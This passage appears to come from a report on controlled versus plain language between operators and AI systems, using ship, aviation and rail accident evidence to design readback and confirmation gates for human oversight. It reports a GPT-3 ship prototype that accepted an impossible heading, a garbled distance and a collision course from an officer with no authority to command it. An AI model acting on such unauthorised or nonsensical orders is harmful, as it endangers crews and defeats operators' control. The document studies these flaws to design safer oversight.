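In open dialogue, the system could say: "Bravo is the pump that's running. The last shift switched over from Alpha an hour ago. Closing Foxtrot two five would starve Bravo. Did you mean Foxtrot two four, on Alpha?" The system guesses wrong because it assumes the operator wants to isolate the stopped pump. But the operator can answer, "No, Bravo's the one that's leaking. Start Alpha first, then stop Bravo and close its valve." The system has caught the operator's mistake about which pump is running, and the operator has corrected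 the system's guess, before anything moves. A system that silently closed Alpha's valve would have acted on the same wrong guess without giving the operator a chance to correct it.

### The reply from supporters of controlled language

The obvious reply is to add the missing phrase, so that the system could say, "Order assumes pump Bravo stopped. Pump Bravo running." That is eight words instead of 31, and takes about three seconds to say instead of 12 at an ordinary speaking rate. It also leaves out the wrong guess about Alpha, which a hurried operator might have accepted. In the earbuds and apartments experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions let more errors through. A long list of phrases is also less of a burden for an AI system than for a sailor, since the system can store thousands of them and the operator only has to recognise them.

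In this case, the new phrase seems at least as good as open dialogue. It works less well when the evidence conflicts, for example when Bravo's motor is drawing current but the flow meter shows no flow. "Pump Bravo running" would then state a doubtful inference as a fact. The designers could add a phrase for conflicting sensors, but they would have to think of it beforehand, and the system would still need to work out what the order assumed.

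Supporters also point to how people speak when they can choose their own words. Before the ship American Liberty hit several vessels and barges on the Mississippi, its pilot wanted more engine speed and said, "bring her up slow…whenever you can". The master heard less urgency than the pilot intended, and the mate took the words as a suggestion. The accident caused more than $40 million in damage. The pilot later said he was being polite, as he had been trained to be. Ziegler, who recounts the accident, also cites research on aircraft cockpits in which junior crew members tended to hint and their superiors tended to ignore them. An AI system that said "you may want to double-check which pump is running" would invite the same response.

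Long messages also cause delay and confusion. Boström notes that a radio listener cannot signal trouble until the speaker has finished. At the Chinese port, a crew reported that they were starting to raise the anchor. The officer asked in one turn where the ship was and then about the report itself, and the crew answered only the second question. Poelitz and colleagues write that AI models make shared understanding harder by, among other habits, giving overlong replies and leaving people to do most of the work of reaching it. They also cite an experiment in which people made less effort to repair misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI system. If operators do the same, an AI system could express its doubt clearly and still not be corrected.

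Advocates of open dialogue can answer that a system can be brief and blunt without choosing its sentences from a list. Designers could require it to state any conflict first, in one sentence and without hedging, and to explain only if the operator asks. That would remove much of the delay while leaving the system free to describe a conflict nobody had anticipated. The requirement would itself be a mild form of controlled language, because it dictates the order of messages.

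## The case for restricting some messages and not others

The third position is that operators and AI systems should use controlled language for orders, authorisations and confirmations, because a mistake in one of these can move a valve or turn a ship. They would use plain language for questions, explanations and doubts, which change nothing until somebody acts on them. Aviation already works roughly this way.

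### Aviation's two levels

Under ICAO's rule, pilots and controllers use standard phraseology where a phrase fits and plain language where none does. They need plain language for emergencies, unusual events and clarifications, according to Wynne's *The Psychological Reality of ESP Processing*. The rule depends on whether a phrase exists rather than on what the message does, but sorting messages by what they do would give a similar result, since clearances and readbacks have standard phrases and a description of a strange vibration doesn't.

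A pilot can memorise every standard phrase and still be unable to describe a fault that none of them covers. ICAO therefore added a requirement for general proficiency in English, which member states had to implement in 2011. A 2017 review for Britain's aviation regulator, quoted by Wynne, found that the minimum levels of proficiency were "not fully present in international aviation".

The crash of Avianca Flight 52 in 1990 shows how plain language can fail. After a long wait over New York and a missed approach, the first officer told the controller, "we're running out of fuel". The controller asked whether his instructions were fine "with you and your fuel", and the first officer said, "I guess so, thank you very much." The captain told him in Spanish to say that they had an emergency, and he replied that he already had. He had never used the standard words for an emergency, and the controller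 assumed that the aircraft was low on fuel but had enough to land. The engines failed minutes later and 73 people died. A standard phrase for this situation already existed, and the rules called for it, though better English might also have helped. The accident supports reserving fixed words for any message that obliges others to act, even when the rest of the conversation is in plain language.

A 2012 accident in South Carolina suggests that plain language sometimes works better than a set term. A private pilot whose direction instruments had failed told the controller that he was "no gyro". The controller did not understand what this implied and directed him to make another instrument approach. The pilot lost control during the approach and crashed. The term was short and technically correct, but the controller might have discovered the problem by asking in plain words what the pilot could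 no longer do.

### From a question to an order

Suppose again that pump Bravo is running with a leaking seal and the operator wants to take it out of service. As in the toy language for valves, a gate lets through only commands that the operator has authorised in controlled form. The conversation would have five steps.

1. **Open inquiry.** The operator asks in any words how to isolate Bravo. The AI system explains that Alpha has to take over first, and the operator says, "Fine, take Bravo out once Alpha's up." The gate ignores all of this.
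2. **Proposed order.** The AI system puts what it has understood into controlled form: "Request. Stop pump Bravo after pump Alpha has started." The operator either adopts the proposal or corrects it, and in both cases says the whole order, beginning with "instruction".
3. **Readback.** The AI system repeats the operator's order, and a separate program checks that the command waiting at the gate matches it.
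4. **Confirmation.** The operator says "execute" if the readback is right, and corrects it if not.
5. **Execution.** The gate releases the command when the instruments show that the execution condition is true, and the AI system reports "done".

The second step is the most important. By "up", the operator meant that Alpha was delivering full pressure, but the AI system interpreted it to mean that the motor had started. That difference could easily go unnoticed in conversation. The controlled form requires an execution condition, so the AI system has to state one interpretation, and the operator can answer, "Instruction. Stop pump Bravo after pump Alpha has reached four bar."

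The comparison in the third step guards against a mistake that people make too. In April 2024, according to Wynne, a controller told a United crew to hold short of a runway, and the crew read back that they would cross it. Nobody noticed the error, and a Southwest aircraft had to abandon its take-off at 110 knots. A program can easily catch such a mismatch when the order and readback have the same fixed form.

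The operator gets two chances to catch a misreading. If the proposal exposes a share *p* of misreadings and the readback exposes a share *q* of the rest, oversight reliability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, or 80% when *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%. But an operator who skimmed the proposal may also skim the readback, since it contains much the same words, and then *q* is close to zero and the second check adds almost nothing. Making the operator say the order instead of just approving it is meant to raise *p*, though it takes a few seconds each time.

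Under this design, a false explanation can still lead to a correctly worded order, and no form of readback will catch the error. If the AI system says that a valve feeds only Bravo when it also feeds a compressor's cooler, the operator may order the valve closed, hear a correct readback and confirm. Supporters could require controlled language for the facts on which an order depends, and take those facts directly from instruments or plant drawings. That seems right for a few critical facts, such as which pump is running, but extending it to everything an operator might rely on would leave little open dialogue.

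### Who may switch

The operator and the AI system should both be free to leave controlled language at any time. The AI system needs this freedom to object when an order rests on a false belief, and the operator needs it to ask what an odd proposal means. An objection should suspend the order until the operator repeats or replaces it. To keep repeated objections from stalling the plant, designers could allow the AI system one objection per order unless the situation changes.

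Only the operator should be able to make a conversational remark count as an order. The AI system may propose an order, but if it could also treat a casual remark as authorisation, restricting the wording of orders would give no protection.

Orders to stop need an exception, because an operator who shouts "stop" should not have to use the right marker first. At Chicago's O'Hare airport in 2010, a controller saw smoke coming from the brakes of a Polish airliner and told the crew they "might want to pull into the pad". The crew did not respond until he said, "just stop JUST STOP". But in a plant, stopping everything can be dangerous, for example when Bravo has stopped and Alpha is not yet delivering water. Designers would have to define "stop" for each procedure, perhaps as "start nothing further", and operators would have to know the definition.

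### Messages between autonomous ships

Ships without crews raise the same problem, because navigators often settle doubtful encounters by radio. One proposal would replace much of that talk with data. Each ship would transmit its planned route, which nearby navigators would see on their electronic charts. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2026) recommends standardised sharing of such data over VDES, a system for exchanging digital data by marine radio.

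A route alone does not settle who should give way, so researchers in Szczecin, Poland, have developed an algorithm that negotiates. The ships build their messages from an ontology, a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them. Pańka and Wołejsza (2023), in *Inference Processes in the Automatic Communication System for Autonomous Vessels*, divide the messages into questions and statements, and then into categories such as information, intention, permission, request and demand. The distance between the ships determines which categories they may use. Between eight and three nautical miles, they exchange speeds and intentions and can negotiate. Below two miles, they can request manoeuvres from each other. Once neither ship can avoid a collision by its own manoeuvre alone, negotiation ends, and each ship only announces what it is doing and demands a manoeuvre from the other.

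In one simulated head-on encounter, a ship called Alfa offered to turn 8 degrees to starboard. Beta refused because it required a passing distance of 1.5 miles. Alfa then offered 12 degrees, Beta accepted, and they passed 1.5 miles apart. The researchers also replayed a real encounter from 2012, in which the Baltic Ace and the Corvus J collided after their navigators misunderstood each other's intentions by radio. In the replay, the Corvus J announced a turn of 35 degrees, the Baltic Ace accepted it, and they passed safely.

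Pańka and Wołejsza report more than 30 simulations, another 142 scenarios with two or four vessels, and a 2020 sea trial with two ferries that run between Poland and Sweden. No ships collided. The simulations assumed open water, good visibility, calm weather and a copy of the system on both ships. A later paper, *Anticollision communication ontology technique implementation with MANET networking*, extends the messages to larger groups of ships and to shore stations.

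These are good results for communication between machines. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the measure of success was the distance between the ships, not whether a navigator would notice a wrong message. The system can wait for a navigator to approve each message and manoeuvre, or act on its own while the navigator watches, and oversight could differ a great deal between the two modes.

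Crews without the system would need a translation. Hatłas-Sowińska and Misztal (2024), in *Application of a text mining method in navigation and communication*, built a prototype that turns coded messages into English sentences. They also designed a model to turn a navigator's words into code, but left implementing it and measuring accuracy for later. In one of their examples, the English sentence is "Then alter course slightly to port", but the code contains only a change of course to port. It has no place for "slightly" or for a number of degrees, and it labels the message as information, although the speaker wants the other ship to turn. A crew reading the English would not know that the code was vaguer.

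### A conversation with an autonomous ship

In their Norwegian master's thesis, *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, Hodne and Skåden (2022) took the opposite approach and let crews talk to an autonomous ship in their own words. They built a chat program on GPT-3, a 2020 language model far weaker than current ones, and typed in a description of the ship's surroundings and plans by hand. Seven ship officers and two traffic service operators tried it by video call. The officers had to avoid colliding with the autonomous ship, called Automat Express, in a scenario based on a fatal 2021 accident in the Baltic. The traffic operators had to warn it about another vessel hidden behind a small island.

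Eight of the nine felt they had gained an understanding of the situation, and the group gave the program an average usability score of 67.5 out of 100. Almost all doubted its assurances, and many would have checked with a human operator on shore. One officer asked several times why the ship was turning and was told each time that it was avoiding a collision. He worked out the reason by asking about the ship's destination and whether it would continue west. Open dialogue let him reach the answer through other questions, but he said this took too long.

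The prototype also accepted requests that no ship should accept. When speech recognition garbled a course, it replied that it would steer 2250, although a compass has only 360 degrees. When an officer asked for a passing distance of 0.3 miles, the program registered 70.3 and repeated it in its reply. When he typed "x" because he did not know the right distance, it agreed to keep "x" miles away. A controlled form with a permitted range for each number would have rejected all three, even if the language model had not detected the errors.

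Another officer told Automat Express to steer 280 at maximum speed, and it agreed. He laughed and said he had indirectly told it to crash into him. Both values were within normal limits, so checking the form of the message would not have caught the problem. The prototype lacked a rule about who may give orders. An officer on another ship should be allowed to ask for a change of course, but not to command one. The program was not connected to a ship, so the experiment shows only what it agreed to, and a current model might well have refused.

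Hodne and Skåden suggest that an operator on shore should approve changes negotiated in the chat. They note that an operator responsible for several ships may receive too many requests, but that approving small changes automatically could encourage the operator to trust the system too much. Their full design includes buttons for the IMO's message markers and a direct call to the operator. They regard route exchange and conversation as complementary, because route exchange shows navigators what a ship intends and conversation lets them ask about it. Combining the two comes close to the third position, provided that conversation alone cannot change the route.

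### Plain language under pressure

The main objection to a mixed system is that people switch to plain language at the worst time. Pilots practise standard phrases on every flight but need plain English mostly when something has gone wrong. Wynne cites research showing that people process grammar less well while doing other tasks, and the emergency recordings are full of false starts, such as "how much gas you have- fuel you have". Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe actions by the operators of autonomous ships are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, when a controlled exchange is also most likely to break down.

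Supporters can answer that a longer phrase list doesn't help someone whose problem isn't on it. They can also argue that dividing messages by type, unlike aviation's rule, doesn't keep either form of language for emergencies. An operator who asks the AI system questions in plain language and gives it orders in controlled language on every shift gets daily practice in both.

The AI system can also help phrase orders. A frightened operator might manage only "Bravo, the seal, get it off", and the system could turn that into a short proposed order. Recognising a correct order is probably easier than composing one, but it is also easier to approve a wrong order without checking it enough, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The operator should therefore still have to say the order, at least when a mistake could not be undone.

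The Polish algorithm allows fewer kinds of message as time runs out. This suits ships, which can do little in the last minute except turn or change speed. A plant could likewise keep a few emergency orders, such as shutting down a unit, that operators rehearse and can give without discussion. This would work when the safe action is known in advance. With an unfamiliar fault, however, the operator may first have to ask what is happening, and a rule against questions could lead to a quick, correctly worded order to close the wrong valve.

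## Shipping: accident reports, radio recordings and the standard phrases

The Standard Marine Communication Phrases are the IMO's 2001 list of more than 3,000 phrases. They cover the main safety-related communication between ships, between ship and shore, and on board, both in routine work such as berthing and in emergencies. The eight message markers are part of the same system. Using the phrases requires a basic knowledge of English.

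An international convention requires officers to be able to understand and use the phrases before they can take charge of a navigational watch on a ship of 500 gross tonnage or more. This requirement covers officers' ability, not what they say at sea. For that, the IMO "strongly recommends" the phrases over other wordings, according to The Nautical Institute's *The IMO Standard Marine Communication Phrases* (2013).

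Passing a course in the standard phrases doesn't prove that an officer can speak English. In *Voice and Text Messaging in Ship Communication* (Porathe, Eklund and Goransson, 2021), Porathe recalls working in 2011 with fourth-year cadets at an East Asian maritime college. All of them had passed the required course, but none could speak English, so he needed an interpreter.

### Where the familiar figures come from

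People who write about maritime English often say that poor communication causes a third of accidents at sea. In 2013 the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, made the stronger claim that a third of accidents happen "primarily due to insufficient command of Maritime English", but named no study. *Exploring the Linguistic Features of Ship-Shore Communication* (Zhao, 2026) attributes "over 30%" to communication problems, particularly poor English, and cites a 2005 paper by Trenkner and Cole. *Studying the impact of contextual factors on language barriers in maritime safety* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says that communication breakdowns contribute to "up to one-third" of accidents, and gives industry analyses as the source.

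These claims differ because two people with perfect English can misunderstand each other, and a misunderstanding can contribute to an accident without being its main cause. The weakest claim, that communication breakdowns play some part in a third of accidents, has the best support. *Enhanced human factor and causation analysis in maritime accidents* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 682 reports by eight investigation agencies and found communication breakdowns in 224 of them, or 33%.

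Other counts are lower. *The causes of maritime accidents in the period 2002-2016* (Acejo, Sampson and colleagues, 2018) covered 693 reports and put communication failures at 23.5%, according to *Exploring Miscommunication at Sea* (Ziegler, 2024). Ziegler also cites a study of 135 British reports that put communication at 5.9%, but it classed some communication problems as problems with how the ship was run. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a communication failure.

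Another common claim is that human error causes 80% of accidents and that communication contributes to half of those, which would be 40% of the total. Bouyssou Chen (2026), in *Marine Accident Investigation*, takes this claim from a 2025 article by Gabedava and Hu. The Nautical Institute also gives a figure of 40%, but only for collisions that involve human error and happen in areas with a traffic service. It calls 40% the upper limit for the share of these collisions to which communication contributes, and again names no study.

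Estimates of the share of accidents attributed to human error range from 57%, in a study of Greek-flagged ships that Ziegler cites, to 96%, the top of the range that Liu and colleagues give. In *Behind the Headlines*, Tang, Acejo and colleagues analysed 319 reports and found that more than a quarter of the causes identified, including poor design, technical failure and mistakes by third parties, had nothing to do with seafarers. One accident can have several causes, so both findings can be true, and "80% human error" does not mean that better conduct by crews would prevent 80% of accidents.

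None of these percentages measures how much the phrases help. They don't even show whether poor communication makes an accident more likely, because researchers would also need to know how common poor communication is on voyages that end safely.

### Sixty American accidents

Ziegler searched the reports of the US National Transportation Safety Board and selected 60 from 1995 to 2022 in which communication or language had contributed to the accident. Some of her printed percentages don't match her counts, so the table uses percentages recalculated from the counts. The categories overlap.

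| Finding | Reports | Share of 60 | Printed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone failed to share plans or to ask for clarification or confirmation | 44 | 73% | 62%, 73% and 78% |
| Miscommunication happened on the bridge | 40 | 67% | 76% |
| Politeness, rank or another social factor contributed | 37 | 62% | 62% |
| Differences in rank or power contributed | 19 | 32% | 32% |
| Poor English contributed | 11 | 18% | 12% and 18% |

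Ziegler chose reports in which communication had gone wrong, so the 73% is a share of those accidents, not of accidents in general. But Liu and colleagues cite it as the share of "offshore industry accidents" with a communication failure.

The comparison within the sample is more useful. For every accident in which people's English was inadequate, there were four in which they failed to share or check information. In one accident, two container ships, the St. Louis Express and the Hammersmith Bridge, collided in the Western Scheldt in the Netherlands. The pilot of the St. Louis Express spoke Dutch with the traffic service, which the master could not follow. About a minute before the collision, the traffic service asked whether the ships had enough room to pass. The master expected the pilot to translate anything important, so he didn't ask what they had said. The bosun, on watch at the bow,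 saw the other ship but assumed that the bridge had seen it too. Standard phrases in English would have let the master understand the traffic service's question, but would not have made the bosun report what he saw.

The sinking of the El Faro in Hurricane Joaquin is a better argument for message markers. The second mate called the captain to suggest a safer course. According to the transcript, she began with "I just wanted" and told him "it isn't lookin' good right now", but she did not directly ask him to change course. If she had begun with "request" or "warning", he could not have mistaken the call for a routine weather update. A junior officer who is afraid to contradict the captain may avoid those words too, unless the rules require one of them in every such call.

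Ziegler also interviewed three pilots and two captains with experience in Alaska. They seldom used the standard phrases and preferred what they called "simple" language. One pilot said that soon after boarding he orders something minor, such as a small change of direction, to see whether the crew carry it out. A misunderstanding then does little harm. An operator could test an AI system this way at the start of a shift, although success with an easy order would be weak evidence that the system would understand a difficult one.

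### A statistical model of 515 accidents

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how strongly language barriers affect accident risk. They collected 515 reports from 2012 to 2022 by agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Hong Kong, Norway and the United States. They used customised versions of ChatGPT to code each report on twelve items, such as language proficiency (low, medium or high) and time pressure (none, moderate or high). They checked a random 30% by hand and found no systematic errors.

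The model treats the twelve items as signs of four underlying conditions, with three items for each. The conditions are communication barriers, strain on people, difficult operating conditions and weak organisation. An item's loading measures how closely it tracks its condition. Low language proficiency has a loading of 0.91 on communication barriers, so communication barriers account for 83% of the variation in that item (0.91 squared is 0.83).

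A different number, the path coefficient, measures how strongly each condition is related to accident risk. For communication barriers it is 0.55, so if barriers increase by one standard deviation and the other three conditions stay the same, the modelled risk increases by 0.55 standard deviations. The coefficients for strain, operating conditions and organisation are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.44.

Liu and colleagues call low proficiency "the most critical factor" because its loading is 0.91, but a loading shows how closely an item tracks an underlying variable, not how much danger it causes. Even if loadings did measure danger, complex navigation would rank higher, at 0.93.

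A bigger problem is that the researchers kept only reports that named language or communication as a cause, so the data contain no safe voyages and no accidents without communication trouble for comparison. None of the twelve items measures accident risk. The coefficient of 0.55 therefore cannot show that a ship with a language barrier is more likely to have an accident.

The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If the four conditions were uncorrelated, the squares of their path coefficients would add up to the share of the variation in risk that the model explains. They add up to 119%, while the paper reports 84.5%. Negative correlations between the conditions could lower the explained share, but Liu and colleagues describe communication barriers and difficult operating conditions as making each other worse.

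A companion study, *A corpus-based quantitative risk assessment of language barriers in maritime safety* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), used 435 reports and put the likelihood of severe accidents due to communication problems at 72%, rising to 93% when human factors are added. These figures come from a model that rests partly on expert judgement, and don't mean that 72 of every 100 ships with communication problems had a severe accident.

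Better statistics would not help much while accident reports leave out what people actually said. Bouyssou Chen interviewed ten accident investigators from eight countries, all volunteers. Nine said they usually do not evaluate departures from communication standards, and two said such departures are hard to quantify. Investigators look instead for a mismatch between what one person said and what another did. In one investigator's example, a pilot orders 20 degrees of starboard rudder and the rudder goes 20 degrees to port. The investigator would ask whether the helmsman misheard and why nobody on the bridge corrected him.

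Investigators can explain a single accident without recording whether the pilot used a standard phrase, but then nobody can use their report to compare accidents with and without the phrases. Investigators also have no standard list of communication failures, so two agencies may classify the same mistake differently.

### How crews talk on the radio

Recordings of ordinary radio traffic avoid some of these problems because researchers don't choose them for their bad outcomes. For *Mind the Gap!* (2020), Boström coded 40 days of radio communication between icebreakers and the ships they were assisting. The ships must stay close together in ice, so a misunderstanding can quickly lead to a collision. Only 16.4% of the icebreakers' messages and 14.0% of the other ships' led to a full closed loop.

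The crews repeated instructions and questions more often than other messages, and often answered information and intentions with only a yes or no. Without a rulebook telling them to, they partly followed the third position, which applies the strictest form to orders. But a stated intention can matter as much as an order when two ships are close together.

Given Boström's figures, a missing readback in an accident report is also weaker evidence that the omission contributed to the accident. If about 85% of routine messages lack a full closed loop, an investigator who examines three messages from before a collision has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one without it, even if the omission had nothing to do with the accident. This assumes that the messages are independent, which they probably aren't, but the chance is at least 85% even if they aren't.

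Studies of other radio traffic also find that crews depart from the standard. Zhao summarises a study by Perea-Barberá and Parada Galindo (2020) of a small collection of routine conversations between ships and with the shore. Only 24% of the conversations followed the rules on message markers, and 47% used the standard phrases as required, although 80% followed the IMO's recommendations in a looser sense. Jurkovič (2022), whom Zhao also cites, found significant departures from the protocols in routine talk between ships and shore.

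Nilsson (2013) analysed 168 hours of radio calls between ships and a traffic service. According to Porathe and colleagues, he found that speakers rarely used the standard phrases but seldom misunderstood each other. He concluded that even this simple communication was "too complex to be adequately pre-scripted" and that maritime colleges should spend the time on general English instead of the phrases.

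Supporters of the standard phrases can reply that a misunderstanding is detectable in a recording only if someone's words or actions reveal it, and that even rare misunderstandings can sink ships. The first point matters for oversight because unnoticed misunderstandings are the most likely to do harm. Still, Nilsson's result is evidence against the idea that routine traffic would be chaotic without a phrasebook.

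Zhao's own study may help explain this. She compared 33 recordings of talk between ships and shore in American waters with casual American conversation. The radio talk contained many more nouns, longer words and far more information for its length. Speakers on a working radio channel may drop much of the usual conversational padding whether or not they use standard phrases. If operators did the same with AI systems, open dialogue would be less wordy than its critics fear, at least on the operator's side.

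### Voice and text

Porathe and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether people ask for clarification when an instruction makes no sense. Four experienced officers and five final-year cadets, all Swedish, steered a 294-metre container ship through a simulated Danish strait. A pilot on shore sent three messages, by radio to four of the participants and as text to the other five. None of the participants had to use standard phrases.

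The first message gave the latitude and longitude of an underwater obstruction. One radio user got the position wrong, but his readback revealed the error and the pilot corrected it. All five text users understood the position. The second message advised ships to keep to the western half of their traffic lane because of shifting sandbanks. Two of the four radio users wrongly thought the advice applied only south of the Great Belt Bridge, while all five text users understood that it applied on both sides.

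The third message deliberately told participants to make an impossible turn, closely around buoy 26 onto a course of 327 degrees without crossing into the oncoming lane. None of the four radio users asked what the pilot meant, though two asked him to repeat the message. Two later said he had obviously meant buoy 25A, and another turned at buoy 26. Three of the five text users wrote back to ask whether he meant 25A.

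The sample is too small to settle much. If the medium made no difference, all three people who asked a clarifying question would still fall into the text group about one time in eight. The radio group also had more experienced officers, who may have been more confident in their guesses. But none of the radio users asked for clarification, even though they could have done so in any words they liked. The text users could reread the message, and several participants said this was reassuring.

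Text also had a drawback, because none of its users repeated a message back and three of the five did not reply to the first one. A pilot who sends an urgent warning needs to know that somebody has read it. Porathe and colleagues suggest using voice for urgent messages and text for the rest. In a plant, an AI system could use both at once by repeating an order aloud and leaving it on the operator's screen.

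### The frigate and the "platform"

In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the oil tanker Sola TS in the Hjeltefjord, north of Bergen. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs the events second by second. The frigate had 137 people on board, seven of whom suffered minor injuries. It later ran aground and sank.

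The frigate was sailing south at 17 knots. Its automatic identification system, which normally transmits a ship's name, position, course and speed, was receiving signals but not sending any. At 02:38 the officer of the watch had telephoned the Fedje traffic centre to say that the frigate would enter the area. The operator logged the call but did not track the ship on radar.

At 03:45 the tanker's pilot told the traffic centre by radio that Sola TS was leaving the Sture oil terminal. The frigate's crew were supposed to be listening to that channel, but two officers were starting to hand over the watch. They saw a brightly lit object near the terminal and discussed whether it was a quay, a fish farm or a platform. The object was the tanker, whose deck lights were on for the crew working there and made its navigation lights hard to see. The outgoing officer later recalled reading the name "Sola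 TS" on a display, but both officers thought the object was stationary. The helmsman realised it was a ship, but assumed the officers knew.

Shortly before 03:58 the pilot noticed an unidentified ship approaching and asked the traffic centre for its name. The operator did not know. At 03:59:47, after remembering the earlier telephone call, he suggested that it might be Helge Ingstad. The pilot called the frigate nine seconds later, when it was about 875 metres away.

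Once the officer had confirmed that the frigate was the approaching ship, the pilot said, "You must turn to starboard immediately." The officer refused because the frigate would then pass too close to the lit object, though investigators could not make out the officer's word for it. The pilot repeated the order. At 04:00:27, with 500 metres between the ships, the officer offered to turn a few degrees to starboard after passing "the platform on our starboard side". There was no platform; the officer had mistaken the tanker's lights for a fixed obstacle and thought the call came from one of three other ships approaching from the south. The frigate and the tanker collided 48 seconds after the officer's offer.

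The conversation seems to have been in Norwegian, so poor English was not the problem. The five kinds of communication failure help to identify what went wrong.

| Kind of failure | On the night of the collision |
|---|---|
| Mishearing | None that is known to have mattered |
| Wrong referent | The officer attributed the pilot's call to another ship |
| Wrong meaning or execution condition | The officer understood "immediately" but would turn only after passing the supposed platform |
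| Different pictures of the situation | The pilot knew that the tanker was moving, while the officer thought that its lights were a fixed object |
| Silence | The helmsman did not say that the object was a ship, and the traffic centre did not adequately tell other ships that the tanker was leaving |

The third row is a consequence of the fourth. The officer's condition was sensible given a false belief about the platform. As with the order to close Bravo's valve, a readback would not have revealed that belief. Putting "instruction" in front of the order would not have helped either, because the officer already knew it was an order.

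The officer objected and gave a specific reason, as supporters of open dialogue want an AI system to do, but the reason contained the mistake. Someone who knew those waters could have worked out that the only "platform" to starboard was the tanker, but neither the pilot nor the traffic operator did so in time, and nobody asked which platform the officer meant. The operator later said that he could not understand why the frigate would not turn.

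Operators could face the same difficulty with an AI system that refuses an order because of something that does not exist. An honest explanation makes oversight more reliable only if the operator has time to understand it and correct the mistake. The pilot could have made the mistake easier to correct by adding one fact to the order: "We are the lights on your starboard side, and we are moving." Designers could require an AI system and its operator to state the fact behind any urgent order or refusal, in a fixed place in the message. The frigate's officer did give the reason, however, so the listener would also have to be required to check it.

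Accident Investigation Board Norway made 15 recommendations, on matters such as the training and experience of the frigate's officers, the identification system, deck lights and traffic monitoring. One was for better traffic information from the shore, but none concerned the wording of radio messages. That omission seems right for this accident, although Bouyssou Chen's interviews suggest that investigators might not examine wording closely even in accidents where it mattered more.

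### Measuring whether the phrases reduce errors

None of these studies measures whether the Standard Marine Communication Phrases reduce errors. The accident counts include no comparison with safe voyages, and the radio studies measure compliance but not whether people who comply make fewer errors. Comparing accidents before and after 2001 would not isolate the phrases' effect, because ships acquired automatic identification systems in the same decade.

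Researchers who model accident reports also disagree about what to recommend. Liu and colleagues want crews to switch to strict phrases and mandatory readbacks during short, risky manoeuvres such as entering a narrow channel. Hao and colleagues conclude that improving radio communication matters more for preventing collisions than the standardised protocols that earlier studies emphasised. Neither team tested its recommendation on crews.

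A simulator experiment could do so by assigning bridge crews at random to four groups: standard phrases with mandatory readbacks, standard phrases without them, plain language with readbacks, and plain language without them. This would separate the effect of wording from that of readbacks, which maritime training usually teaches together. The plain-language crews would spend as many hours on general English as the others spent on the phrases, which would also test Nilsson's proposal.

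Each crew would then face the same planted misunderstandings, such as a digit lost in noise, two buoys with similar numbers, and an order from a ship the crew has mistaken for a platform. The main measure would be the share that each crew corrected before its ship reached a fixed danger point. Researchers should also record how long each correction took, since even a reliable phraseology could be dangerous in a narrow channel if it is slow.

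Such an experiment would need far more people than Porathe's nine. Suppose crews correct 60% of the misunderstandings in plain language and 75% with the standard phrases. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 planted misunderstandings in each group. If every crew faced six, that would be 25 crews per group. Crews also differ in overall skill, so a realistic number is nearer 40 per group, or 80 in all.

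Researchers could use the same design to measure how reliably people catch an AI system's mistakes, by replacing one speaker with an AI system that misreads a known share of orders. A simulator would not show whether people keep using the phrases after months of routine work, when Boström's crews were leaving most communication loops open. To test that, traffic centres could adopt the rules at different, randomly assigned times over a year or two. Researchers could then compare recordings and near misses between centres that had adopted the rules and centres that had not yet done so.

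## Rail: recorded errors and communication rules

A British signaller told someone waiting to drive over a rural level crossing, "You've got one to cross." The signaller meant that one more train had to pass first. The driver understood "one minute" and set off immediately, but the train missed the vehicle. RSSB's *Safety Critical Communications* (2017), the manual for operational rail staff in Britain, opens with this incident.

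RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, lists only five standard words and phrases, compared with the IMO's 3,000 for ships. "Correction" means the speaker will restate something, "repeat back" asks for a readback, and "this is an emergency call" begins an emergency call. "Over" and "out" are for radios that carry only one voice at a time. Most of RSSB's other rules cover who leads a conversation, the order in which people say things, and how they pronounce letters and numbers. Danish and Swedish railways, whose staff speak different languages, agreed on 150 terms for their cross-border line.

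### The British rules

In every call, one person has lead responsibility for making sure that both parties understand each other. The railway's Rule Book assigns the lead by role, regardless of seniority. A signaller leads when talking to anyone except the operator who controls the electricity supply. Where no rule applies, the person who started the conversation leads. The leader asks for a readback if the other person hasn't given one. If the readback is wrong, the leader restates the actions and asks for another.

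Leading the call is separate from being in charge of the work. When a signaller and the head of a track team agree how to keep trains away, the signaller leads the call, but the head of the team remains responsible for the team's safety. Similarly, a plant could make an AI system responsible for asking for missing confirmations without giving it authority over any valves.

RSSB wants every message to be accurate, brief, clear and professional, which it shortens to ABC-P. Speakers first say who and where they are, then give information, then actions, and end with confirmation. The actions come late so that they are fresh in the listener's mind for the readback. Staff use the phonetic alphabet to identify signals, points and trains. They say numbers digit by digit in groups of fewer than five, except in measurements such as "four hundred metres". Nobody should say 00:00 or 24:00, because the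 listener might not know which day is meant, so 23:59 is followed by 00:01.

One of RSSB's sample calls is between a signaller and a points operator. Points are movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. The signaller's equipment can't confirm that a set of points is in its normal position, so the operator has to move the points by hand, next to a line still carrying trains.

| Step in the call | What it guards against |
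|---|---|
| The operator gives a role, name, junction and phone number, and the signaller repeats them | Instructing the wrong person, or someone at the wrong junction |
| They agree on what is wrong with the points and why the signaller needs them in the normal position | Different pictures of the job |
| The signaller identifies the points and asks the operator to move them, lock them and call back | Moving the wrong points, or sending a train before the operator has locked them |
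| The operator repeats this and the signaller says it is correct | Mishearing or misunderstanding the order |
| The signaller says that the up line is blocked but trains are running on the down line, and the operator repeats this | The operator stepping in front of a train |

The sample call departs from RSSB's own rules. The operator receives the order before hearing which line is still open, although information should come before actions. The signaller answers the last readback with "thanks" instead of confirming it. RSSB also asks people to repeat messages in their own words, not "parrot fashion", but the speakers in its examples repeat them almost word for word.

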